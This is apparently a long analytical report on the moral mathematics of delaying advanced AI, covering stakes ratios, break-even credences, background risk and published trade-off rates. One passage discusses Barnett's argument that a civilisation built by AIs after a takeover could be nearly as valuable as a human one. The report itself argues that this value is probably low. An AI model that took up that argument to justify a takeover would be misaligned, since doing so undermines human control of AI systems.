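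Humanity's future lifespan is the hardest part to estimate. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) collects several benchmarks. Our species has survived natural disasters for over 200,000 years, which suggests at least another 87,000 if nature were the only danger. Comparison with similar species suggests about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Technology protects people from some natural dangers but also creates new ones, so none of these benchmarks is a forecast.

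The table assumes that everyone lives for 100 years with the same quality of life. The space settlement figures come from Greaves and MacAskill, who multiply how long a civilisation might last by how many people its territory could support.

| What follows the people alive now | Later people | R |
|---|---|---|
| One further generation | 8 billion | 1 |
| Fertility stays below replacement | 20–30 billion | about 3 |
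| 87,000 years at the present population | 7 trillion | 870 |
| A million years at the present population | 80 trillion | 10,000 |
| 500 million years at 10 billion people | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 6 million |
| Settlement of the Solar System | 10²⁷ | about 10¹⁷ |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | about 10²⁶ |
| The same, with conscious digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | about 10³⁵ |

Better lives for later people raise R only if people alive now miss out on the improvement. If advanced AI makes everyone's life ten times better, the quality terms cancel.

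### When people alive now live much longer

Bostrom expects existing people to live for 1,400 years, which makes the denominator of R 14 times larger. If later people still live for 100 years, a million-year future at the present population has an R of 1,000,000/1,400, or about 714, instead of 10,000. If a year's delay removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and d is 0.75%, the break-even credence rises from 0.065% to 0.91%.

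R goes back to 10,000 if later people live just as long and there are still 80 trillion of them. Fitting in that many long lives takes either a future 14 times as long or a population of 112 billion. If the population stays at eight billion and the future still lasts a million years, longer lives mean fewer births, and R stays at about 714.

R depends on what share of all future life belongs to people who are already alive. If they get 1% of it, R is 99, and if they get half, R is 1. If nobody dies and nobody is born, R is zero however long the future lasts, and the two moral views never disagree.

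### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

On the total view, delay itself also wastes potential lives, because stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom estimated this loss in 2003. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. With simulated minds instead of biological people, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

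This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion:

1. Suppose the resources remain usable for T years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so T is at least a billion.
2. A delay of t years loses a share t/T of the possible future.
3. Lowering the risk of losing everything by Δ gains a share Δ of it.
4. The two are equal when t = ΔT. With Δ at one percentage point and T at a billion years, t is 10 million years.

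On the total view, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The argument works for any view that adds up value across people without heavily discounting the future, including non-utilitarian ones.

The shorter the future, the less delay a given cut in risk can justify. A cut of one percentage point justifies up to 10,000 years of delay if T is a million years, but only ten years if T is 1,000. In the latter case, a one-year delay that cuts risk by 0.1 points leaves later people no better off. The break-even formula can account for the future time lost to delay by replacing ΔR with (Δ − (1 − p)/T)R, where p is the risk of launching today. For a future of a million years or more, this correction is negligible unless Δ is tiny. The correction assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date. If humanity instead faces a steady yearly risk of ending after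 launch, waiting moves the whole future later without making it shorter.

Bostrom reached a less definite answer for a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Preventing extinction is then very important, but in the same range as fighting poverty and disease. If some people alive today have even a 1% chance of living to benefit, their possible gain may be enormous, perhaps billions of years of subjective experience. To get it, they need civilisation to survive, but they also need to stay alive until then, which is a reason for speed. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting one has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

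That second conclusion also affects R. If existing people could live for a billion years, they would have a large share of the future themselves, and the two views would be much closer than the space settlement figures suggest.

### Danger that continues after a successful launch

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates substitute the future humanity could have for the one it should expect. Humanity could survive AI and still be destroyed by a later catastrophe. In a case that Bostrom once called conservative, a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Several well-known estimates of the risk this century are between 15% and 20%.

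The effect on R is easy to calculate if births keep the population constant. Let k be the yearly extinction risk after a successful launch, and m₁ the yearly death rate from other causes. On average, humanity lasts another 1/k years and a person alive now lives another 1/(m₁ + k) years. Dividing the first by the second, then subtracting 1 to exclude the life-years of people alive now, gives R = m₁/k. This is the average number of times each person is replaced before extinction.

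The table applies this formula, with break-even credences for a year's delay that removes 0.1 percentage points of risk when d is 0.75%.

| Extinction risk per century after success | R, 100-year lives | Break-even credence | R, 1,400-year lives | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | no credence enough | 0.3 | no credence enough |
| 1% | 100 | 6.5% | 7.1 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.65% | 71 | 9.1% |
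| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.065% | 714 | 0.91% |

Continuing risk therefore matters enormously while humanity stays on Earth, but less if the population becomes vast. With enough people to fill the Milky Way, even a 20% risk every century leaves about 4 × 10²⁵ expected lives.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that the more pessimistic we are about existential risk, the less value we should place on preventing any one catastrophe. This weakens the case for delaying AI on the grounds that the world is extremely dangerous in general. If something else will probably destroy humanity within a few centuries, a successful AI launch saves only those few centuries.

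The expected future can still be large if the danger is temporary, which philosophers call the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad doubts it, but AI gives it some support, since a well-controlled superintelligence might prevent wars and engineered pandemics. An estimate that relies on this argument should also include the risk from dangers other than AI, which continue during a delay.

### Smaller populations than the planet could hold

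Estimates based on the number of people a planet can support also don't account for how many children people want. Fertility has fallen from more than five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and it is well below two in most rich countries. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That makes R about 3 if everyone lives equally long, or about 0.2 if only people alive now live for 1,400 years. With R at 3, someone certain of the total view should wait a year only if doing so lowers the risk by at least 0.19 percentage points.

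One objection is that groups with large families will eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. Another objection is that technology will make raising children easier. He points out that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far.

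These answers are good for a world without superintelligence, but much weaker for one in which people stay young for centuries and could have children at 40, 140 or 400. It would also be inconsistent to assume that AI is powerful enough to abolish ageing when estimating the harm from delay, but that it has no effect on population when estimating R. Still, people who could have more children might not want them.

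Space settlement might also be slow. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how hard it is to make a predictable difference to the far future. In the version Thorstad examines, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on humanity's survival does more good than effective health spending if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers need 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney concludes that the far future dominates on some plausible assumptions, but on others it does so only for someone willing to take long-shot gambles.

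### A small chance of a very long future

Defenders of a large R can accept that humanity will probably be short-lived, because R is an average over possible futures and a small chance of a very large future can greatly raise it. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 50% chance that no future people exist only halves the expected number. Compared with a baseline of ten billion people per century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold.

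Suppose someone gives 99% probability to a 20% extinction risk every century, and 1% to a million-year future at the present population. With 100-year lives, the first possibility contributes about 4 to R and the second 100. If the 1% goes to 500 million years at ten billion people instead, R is about 62,500.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), replying to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero extinction risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if a long future were guaranteed. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this reduction hardly matters when the possible population is 10⁵².

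A reader responding to Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog version of his argument, works through a less extreme case. Humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, after which the risk falls to one in a million per century. It has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten centuries, and if it does, it can expect to last another million. With a steady population and 100-year lives, this makes R about 350,000. Even a 5% credence in this scenario adds about 17,000 to the expected value of R.

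Readers of Bentham's Bulldog raise two objections. The first is that the argument needs several extra claims, including that a dangerous technology can, if used well, remove nearly all other dangers. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept that claim. The second is that larger promised rewards are usually less likely, so it is a mistake to hold the probability fixed while making the future ever larger.

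The defenders are right that a moderate chance of a long future is enough to make R large. Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century describes one possible future, and ruling out all safer ones would take great confidence. But the largest values of R depend on probabilities that nobody can check, for populations too large to picture, so it seems more sensible to start with a modest scenario. A 1% chance of a million-year future at the present population makes R 100 with 100-year lives, or about 7 if people alive now live for 1,400 years. For a year's delay that removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, the break-even credences are 0.5% and 7%, respectively.

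### When AI successors have lives that matter

So far, R has measured what is lost if extinction leaves nothing behind. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing, but an AI that took over could build a civilisation of its own. Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the usual case for delaying AI overlooks this difference. In *A reflection on the posts I have written* (2025), he says he considers human extinction a devastating tragedy because it would kill eight billion people. He denies only that it would be astronomically bad, since a valuable civilisation might still spread through the universe without humans.

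To include this argument, let v be the value of the AI-run future divided by the value of the human-run one. A takeover then destroys only (1 − v) of the later value, so R becomes (1 − v)R. This is the share b from the earlier calculation of takeovers that leave people alive. The next table assumes that a year's delay removes 0.5 percentage points of takeover risk, that d is 0.75%, and that a takeover kills everyone.

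| Value of the AI-run future (v) | Share of later value lost | Break-even credence, R = 100 | Break-even credence, R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Compared with the other uncertainties in R, a v of 0.5 makes little difference, since it only doubles the break-even credence. Barnett's argument changes the decision only if v is close to 1. If v is 1, the total view gives no extra reason to prevent a takeover and agrees with the person-affecting view. If v is above 1, a takeover improves the future on the total view. When v is uncertain, the decision depends on its average. For example, if there is a 10% chance that AI successors have no experiences, and v is otherwise 1, a tenth of R remains.

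Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) gives several reasons to think that v could be around 1. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, so it may not be rare. An AI trained on human writing would probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Even a strange goal could bring satisfaction to whoever achieves it, just as buying a luxury watch does for some people. Humans also aren't especially good at maximising well-being, since few want to fill the universe with happy beings and many would rather leave nature alone. Barnett concludes that the value of delay is unclear on the total view. He thinks delay is clearly good only if one values the survival of the human species in itself, a view he rejects as speciesist.

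One reply is that most of the value in a long future may come from deliberate efforts to create well-being, rather than from by-products of work or consumption. Suppose a future is worth 100 units with such efforts and 1 unit without them, and that humans have a 10% chance of making them while misaligned AIs have a 1% chance. The human-run future is then worth 10.9 units on average and the AI-run one about 2, so v is 0.18. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how v could be low even if AIs are fully conscious.

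Another reply is that keeping humans in control preserves options, since people could later decide that AI successors deserve the universe, but nobody could reverse a takeover. Barnett objects that this assumes humanity would use the option well. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, favours giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. On that view, it matters a great deal which AIs take over and how, so a takeover after a failed launch would be a poor way to hand over control.

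Some of Barnett's readers suggest a pause even if AI successors matter as much as people, because developers could use the time to make them more cooperative and less hostile, which would raise v. If the takeover risk is 20% and R is large, raising v from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth 0.2 × 0.01 × R, the same as cutting takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points with v at 0.50. Barnett answers that extra time might instead entrench human biases, and that enforcing a pause could require intrusive state control. Both could happen, and both are reasons to doubt particular pauses, but neither is evidence that v is already as high as it can be.

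Other readers find it monstrous to treat killing humanity as acceptable if the replacements are happy enough. This objection is a reason to have less credence in the total view, or to add a separate rule against killing, but it doesn't show that v is low.

The defence of a high v is strongest against the assumption that v is zero. But the evidence doesn't support 0.99, because nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, or whether those experiences would be good.

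### If the expected future is bad

All these calculations assume that later lives are good on average, which might be false. Factory farming could expand, or digital minds could suffer in enormous numbers. If expected suffering outweighs expected happiness, R is negative, and on the total view the effect on future lives is a reason against preventing extinction.

If R is negative, both views favour launching when a year's delay causes more deaths among people alive now than it prevents. When delay prevents more deaths than it causes and R is negative enough, the person-affecting view favours waiting and the total view favours launching, which reverses their usual disagreement. For example, if Δ is 1 percentage point, d is 0.75% and R is −100, the formula gives a break-even credence of 0.25%, and launching is the better choice at any higher credence in the total view.

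Preventing a takeover can still add value when R is negative, because an AI-run future could be even worse. If the human-run future is worth −10 on the scale of R and the AI-run one −50, avoiding the takeover gains 40. For bad futures, subtracting one value from the other is safer than using the multiplier (1 − v), whose meaning changes when the signs change.

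## How the recommended delay changes with credence

A break-even credence helps a decision-maker decide whether to wait another year, but not how long to wait in total. After that year, they face the same choice again, with a safer system and an older population. In the example of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive now is about nine years. On the total view, it is about 29 years if the future is large and other dangers are modest. For someone unsure between the two views, the best wait lies between these figures, and with equal credence in each view it is often well above the midpoint.

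### When the total view stops favouring delay

The total view doesn't favour waiting forever, because AI is not the only thing that could end humanity. Bostrom describes a minimalist model, published by Binder in 2021, that weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that accumulates while people wait. It works like this:

1. Before the launch, humanity faces the background risk, h, so its chance of getting through t years is e^(−ht).
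2. A launch after t years succeeds with probability 1 − p, where p = p₀e^(−rt) as before. A success ends the background risk.
3. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is e^(−ht)(1 − p).
4. Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as rp, the speed at which AI risk is falling, is greater than h(1 − p), the rate at which other disasters destroy a humanity that would have survived the launch.
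5. The two are equal when p = h/(r + h), and that is the time to launch.

Bostrom summarises the rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Proportional" has to mean relative to the chance of success, not relative to the remaining risk. If it meant relative to the remaining risk, a risk that shrinks by 10% a year would always be shrinking faster than a background risk of 0.1% a year, and nobody following the rule would ever launch. But cutting a 1% risk by a tenth raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as a year of background risk lowers it.

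The table applies the rule to an AI risk that starts at 20%. Each entry gives the risk at launch and the length of the wait.

| Background risk a year (h) | AI risk falls 1% a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0%, after 300 years | 0.09%, after 51 years | 0.01%, after 10 years |
| 0.1% | 9.0%, after 79 years | 0.94%, after 29 years | 0.14%, after 7.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | 8.7%, after 7.9 years | 1.4%, after 3.8 years |

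If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the rule favours launching unless doom is certain. This counterintuitive result follows because a constant background risk eventually destroys humanity, so a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than none. Suppose h is 0.1% a year and a successful launch leads to a million-year future. On average, humanity would last another 1,000 years if it never launched and 10,000 if it launched at a 99% risk of doom. The conclusion depends on the strong assumption that only superintelligence can end the background risk.

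The rule also implies that a threatened government may launch too early for everyone else. Suppose its leaders put the yearly chance of their own destruction in a war at 1%, while the yearly danger to humanity as a whole is 0.1%. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, the government should launch for its own sake when that risk reaches 8.7%, but humanity would do better if it waited until the risk reached 0.94%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 6% could then backfire, because the government would launch at once instead of continuing to wait.

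### How much background risk there is

A yearly h of 0.1% amounts to about 9.5% per century. Nearly all of that risk would have to come from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000. If that were the only background risk, the best delay on the total view in the 20% example would be at least 93 years instead of 29.

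Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually favour faster technological progress. If the danger depends on how advanced technology is, moving quickly through the dangerous levels leaves less time for a disaster. Faster growth also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Halting forever at a dangerous level would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes disaster almost certain.

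Background risk is a reason not to wait indefinitely, but a weak reason to launch today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from making a transition, as it does with an AI launch. In the 20% example, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of AI risk. Background risk would have to exceed 2.6% a year, or 93% per century, for the total view to favour launching immediately. If the AI risk were only 2%, the threshold would be about 0.22% a year, or 19% per century, which is high but not absurd.

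Their main result also applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. A pause on AI holds back one technology while others, including biotechnology, keep advancing, so h could change a lot during the wait. If h started at 0.1%, the best wait on the total view would fall from 29 years to 20 if h grew by 5% a year, and rise to 56 if it shrank by 5% a year.

### Combining the two views

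Neither Bostrom nor Binder combines the two calculations, so the model below is this report's own. It measures everything in years of life per person alive now.

1. E(t) is the average remaining life of people alive now if the launch comes after t years, as in Bostrom's model. Both moral views count it in full.
2. V is average remaining life after a success, which is 1/m₁ or 1,400 years. The total view also counts later people, whose lives are worth R times as much as V if humanity survives. In expectation, that adds R·V·e^(−ht)(1 − p).
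3. A person with credence c in the total view should choose the t that maximises (1 − c)E(t) + c[E(t) + R·V·e^(−ht)(1 − p)]. This simplifies to E(t) + cR·V·e^(−ht)(1 − p).
4. Differentiating, dividing by V and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best date:

e^(−m₀t)[(m₀ − m₁) − (m₀ + r)p] = cR·e^(−ht)[rp − h(1 − p)]

The left side is the net loss to people alive now from waiting a little longer. The factor e^(−m₀t) is the share of them still alive. The bracket compares deaths during the wait with the fall in AI risk, as in Bostrom's model.

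The right side is the net gain to later people. It is the fall in AI risk minus the loss to background risk, with the difference multiplied by the chance that humanity has survived so far and by cR. Waiting is worthwhile while the right side is larger than the left. If the left side is negative, people alive now still gain from waiting, so both views favour waiting at any date before the total view's optimum.

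The model leaves out people who are born and die during the wait, and assumes m₀ covers every cause of death before launch. Like all the break-even credences, it also relies on the common scale.

### The best delay for each weight on the future

The table gives the best wait in years when a 20% risk falls by 10% a year and h is 0.1%. The columns use Bostrom's death rate, a constant 0.76%, and the realistic rate that rises with age.

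| Credence times stakes ratio (cR) | 2.5% deaths a year | 0.76% | Rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people alive now only) | 0.7 | 11 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 22 | 19 |
| 10 | 21 | 25 | 23 |
| 35 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| 100 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
| Later people only | 29 | 29 | 29 |

With Bostrom's death rate, giving the future even a tiny weight changes the recommendation from launching within a year to waiting many years. With a realistic death rate the change is smaller, because a nine-year wait is already best for people alive now. The bottom row is the same in every column, since ordinary deaths during the wait don't affect whether later generations exist.

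At a cR of about 4, the best launch date is roughly halfway between the dates that are best under each view alone, both with Bostrom's death rate and with death rates that rise with age. At lower values, concern for people alive now makes the best date much earlier. Above about 35, the best date is within three years of the total view's, and a higher credence in the total view or a bigger future barely changes it.

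The later years of waiting add much less to humanity's chance of survival than the earlier ones. With realistic death rates, a launch after nine years gives humanity a 91% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. A 15-year wait raises this to 94.5%, and the full 29 years to 96%. The share of people alive today who die during the wait rises from 7% to 13% and then 29%.

### From weights to credences

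The credence that corresponds to a cR of 4 or 35 depends on the stakes ratio, R. The examples of possible futures assume the present population and 1,400-year lives.

| R | A future of this size | Credence that moves the date halfway (cR = 4) | Credence that moves it within three years of the total view's (cR = 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 15,000 years | 40% | no credence enough |
| 700 | about a million years | 0.6% | 5% |
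| 10,000 | about 14 million years | 0.04% | 0.35% |

When R is 10, ordinary differences in moral opinion change the recommended delay substantially. Someone with 10% credence in the total view should wait about 13 years, and someone certain of it about 23. When R is 700, the recommended delays for these two people differ by only about 15 months. The delay then varies mainly across credences between roughly 0.1% and 5%, which correspond to waits of 12 and 26 years. Few people hold moral credences precisely enough to know where they fall in that range.

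Credence (c) and the size of the future (R) appear in the formula only as a product, because the gain to later people is weighted by both their number and the chance that they count. Halving c therefore has the same effect as halving R. Someone who doubts the total view but expects a vast future can favor the same launch date as someone who accepts the total view but expects a short future.

The same condition gives a break-even credence for each further year of waiting, and this credence rises as the wait goes on. The values below are for R = 700, with death rates that rise with age and the whole plan made today.

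| Years already waited | AI risk | Break-even credence for waiting longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.8% | both favour waiting |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 28 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.8% | both favour launching |

Someone with 1% credence in the total view has good reason to continue the delay after ten years but not after 25. A low break-even credence for the next year of delay is therefore no argument for an open-ended pause.

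### A limited sacrifice for future generations

A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper considered a related case in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With Bostrom's death rate and the 20% example, this sacrifice moves the launch from eight months to 11 years and reduces average remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,008. The combined model gives the same 11 years when cR is about 2.2, which requires a credence of only 0.3% if R is 700. If the death rate rises with age, the 10% sacrifice moves the launch from nine years to 24.

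The reader's method limits how much people alive now can lose, however large the future is, while maximising expected moral value does not. In this example the loss is moderate even without a limit, as waiting the full 29 years lowers their average remaining life by 16% compared with the date that is best for them. At Bostrom's death rate, the reduction would be 38%.

Another reader asked Bostrom whether a "moral parliament" that gave only some weight to person-affecting views would reach a similar date to his. In such a parliament, each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. If the two sides had equal numbers, they might well settle on a delay of about 20 years. Compared with 29 years, this lowers humanity's probability of survival by 0.6 percentage points and gives each person alive now an extra 122 years of life on average, which looks like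 a reasonable compromise. Under expected moral value with R at 700, however, the 0.6 points are worth about 5,800 years per person on the total view, so anyone with more than about 2% credence in that view should prefer the longer delay. People who find this too one-sided are objecting to the use of expected moral value, so a better estimate of h or r won't satisfy them.

### When background risk is higher or lower

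In the combined model, background risk changes the date the total view recommends far more than any other parameter except the rate of safety progress. The next table repeats the calculation at Bostrom's death rate.

| cR | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 27 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 35 | 39 | 26 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 45 | 28 | 7.8 |
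| Later people only | 51 | 29 | 7.9 |

The limits of 4 and 35 therefore apply to only one level of background risk. If h is 0.01%, reaching the halfway date requires a cR of about 9, and getting within a tenth of the total view's wait requires about 110. If h is 1%, the required values are about 1.5 and 12.

The two views recommend more similar delays when the background risk h is high, because waiting then endangers everyone who counts under either view. On the person-affecting view, waiting should end when rp falls to m₀(1 − p) − m₁. On the total view, it should end when rp falls to h(1 − p). If h were as large as m₀, the two thresholds would differ only by the tiny m₁.

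At realistic death rates, a 1% background risk more than doubles people's yearly chance of dying, so the death rate has to include it. Including it cuts the best wait for people alive now from nine years to about three, and the best wait on the total view from 29 years to eight. The gap between the two shrinks from 20 years to under five.

Disasters that humanity would recover from, which Bostrom mentions in the comments on the forum version, have the opposite effect. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills half the population adds 0.5 percentage points to the death rate and nothing to h. The recommended delay is then a little under six years for people alive now, and still 29 years on the total view.

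The views also converge if people become much safer without superintelligence, for example through progress against ageing. Bostrom thinks a person-affecting view would favour going far more slowly and cautiously if people could be both individually and collectively safe. Suppose medicine had already cut ordinary mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year, and the only additional background risk was 0.1%. If a successful launch would not otherwise improve people's lives, the person-affecting view would recommend waiting about 29 years, almost exactly as long as the total view recommends.

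### Other starting risks and uneven progress

The gap between the two views' recommended delays is fairly stable across starting risks. With realistic death rates, h at 0.1% and risk falling by 10% a year, the person-affecting view favours launching immediately at a starting risk of 5%, while the total view favours waiting 16 years. At 50%, the person-affecting view favours waiting 16 years and the total view 38, and at 80% the waits are 19 and 42 years. If the AI risk is below 0.94%, both views favour launching now.

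Uneven safety progress can make the exact credence matter much less. In the earlier phased example, progress slows to 5% a year after 15 months, when the risk is 12%, and the best wait for people alive now is about 1.4 years. If progress slows again, to 1% a year, after another ten years, the total view favours waiting a little over 11 years, until the second slowdown, when the risk is 7.2%. After that, waiting would remove less AI risk each year than the background risk adds.

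Any value of cR above about 1.7 gives that same 11-year date. When R is 700, everyone whose credence in the total view is above 0.25% should choose it, so people with credences of 1% and 90% should agree on the date unless they disagree about when that slowdown will come.

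## Testing published trade-off rates and their sensitivity

Few people who argue about pausing AI state a credence in the total view, but some state a trade-off rate, the smallest cut in risk that would make a year's delay worthwhile. Four rates from a single online discussion range from 0.002 to 1 percentage points. Solving the break-even formula backwards gives the weight on future people that would justify each rate.

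### Four rates from one discussion

Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI mostly disagree about facts. Neither side gains if AI kills everyone, so whether faster AI would benefit the people who want it depends on how dangerous it is. Several readers replied that they also disagree about values, and some gave numerical trade-off rates.

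Logan Riggs reasons that about 1% of people die every year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of doom by at least 1 percentage point. When Michael Dickens pointed out that this gives no weight to people not yet born, Riggs agreed and said that valuing them would drastically lower the threshold.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gives a rate of 0.1 points of existential risk per year of delay. This allows for the chance that a nuclear war, a pandemic or some other outside shock disrupts society during the wait. If deaths during the wait were the only downside, the rate would be 0.002 points per year.

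Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, guesses that societies would endorse about 0.01 points. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

At break-even, cR = d/Δ − 1. The table sets d, the loss from delay, at 0.7%, Greenblatt's figure for yearly deaths, and converts cR into a credence for two possible sizes of the future.

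| Rate per year of delay | Whose rate | Implied cR | Credence if R = 100 | Credence if R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Riggs, people alive now only | no weight on the future | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt, with outside shocks | 6 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 0.01 points | Habryka, guess about societies | 69 | 69% | 0.69% |
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, deaths only | 349 | no credence enough | 3.5% |

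The formula gives −0.3 for the 1-point rate. Someone who cared only about people alive now would already accept a year's delay for 0.7 points, so the extra 0.3 points comes from Riggs's rounding of the death rate.

### Why the credences are reconstructions

None of these writers states a credence or a stakes ratio, and a trade-off rate determines only the product of the two. Greenblatt describes himself as mostly longtermist, meaning that he gives most weight to the far future. If that amounts to a credence of at least 50% in the total view, his rate of 0.002 implies an R of no more than about 700. With a credence of 50% and an R of 10,000, he should accept a year's delay for 0.00014 points. His rate may be higher because he expects a smaller future, sees some value in a future run by AIs, or does not let his concern grow in proportion to the number of people.

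The value of 6 in the table is especially misleading, because outside shocks account for nearly all of the 0.1 points. Greenblatt assumes the American government is already acting strongly against misaligned AI. He puts the chance of a shock that leaves AI in worse hands at around 1% a year. If such a shock raised the eventual risk by ten points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points, so safety research would have to remove that much just to keep the risk from rising. Both of his rates could therefore reflect a moral weight of 349. Habryka initially objected to the 0.1 figure because he read it as a plain trade of extinction risk for speed, but he largely dropped the objection once Greenblatt explained the figure.

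A low rate can also come from caring more about the young than the old. Riggs says that someone who cared mostly about their young children would accept a delay for 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02, because children rarely die. That calculation gives no weight to unborn people. If d is 0.02% instead of 0.7%, Habryka's rate of 0.01 points implies a cR of 1 instead of 69.

People's answers may also depend on the direction of the trade. Greenblatt suspects that people would feel differently about speeding AI up if it added 0.1 points of risk than about slowing it down to remove 0.1 points, although the two choices are equivalent in the formula. Habryka's guess is about speeding up, so it may reflect people's reluctance to add a danger more than the value they place on later generations.

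### Trade-offs for longer delays

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives two verdicts instead of a rate. The essay accepts a one-year delay that would lower extinction risk by 10 points, but rejects a ten-year delay that would lower it by 1 point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Anyone should accept the first trade at ordinary death rates, so the second is more informative. About 8.2% of people alive now would die in ten years, so rejecting the second trade implies a cR below about 7. Using the essay's figure of nearly a billion deaths raises the limit to about 11.

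A person with a cR of 6 would therefore also reject the ten-year delay. The essay's verdicts are much less extreme than they may sound, since they are compatible with any weight on the future from zero to several times the weight on everyone alive now.

*Guys I might be an e/acc* works through a ten-year pause. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological progress.

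1. Sixty million people die each year, and the world's population stays at eight billion.
2. Without a pause, advanced AI arrives in 40 years and has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Total expected deaths are 2.4 billion from ordinary causes and 800 million from AI, or 3.2 billion.
3. With a pause, it arrives in 50 years and the risk is 5%. The totals are 3 billion and 400 million, or 3.4 billion.
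4. The pause therefore causes 200 million extra deaths and halves the chance that humanity ends.

Pausing loses 7.5% of the population but lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, so the break-even cR is only 0.5. With R at 100, any credence above 0.5% in the total view favours pausing. But the essay puts far less weight on the future. It treats preventing 200 million deaths as worth 100 times as much effort as preventing humanity from peacefully dying out. This makes humanity's continuation worth about two million present lives, which corresponds to a cR of 0.00025.

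A reader objected that 200 million is only about 6% of the total, so small errors in the inputs could reverse the result. If the risk without a pause were 12.5% instead of 10%, the two totals would be equal. The author accepted this and called the resulting opposition to a pause extremely weak.

Another reader supposed that a pause reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points and that a trillion people would live after advanced AI. The pause would then save a billion later people in expectation, but a ten-year pause would mean a net loss of 592 million people alive now. The break-even credence in the total view is therefore 59%.

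### Would a one-point rule lead to extinction?

Critics of the 1-point rate object that following it consistently would probably wipe out humanity. Accepting a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress gives a 63% chance of extinction within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Defenders reply that the trade ends once safe AI exists, because people would then have the medicine and would no longer have to choose between human survival and longer lives. On this account, humanity takes the launch risk only once. In the example of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone following the 1-point rule would launch after about seven years, when the risk was still serious at about 9.5%.

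The rule should also become stricter after a success, because its threshold comes from the death rate. If AI medicine cut deaths to 1 in 1,400 people a year, the same reasoning would allow a risk of only 0.07 percentage points for another year. The 63% figure depends on people continuing to accept a 1% risk after the high death rate, their main reason for accepting it, has fallen.

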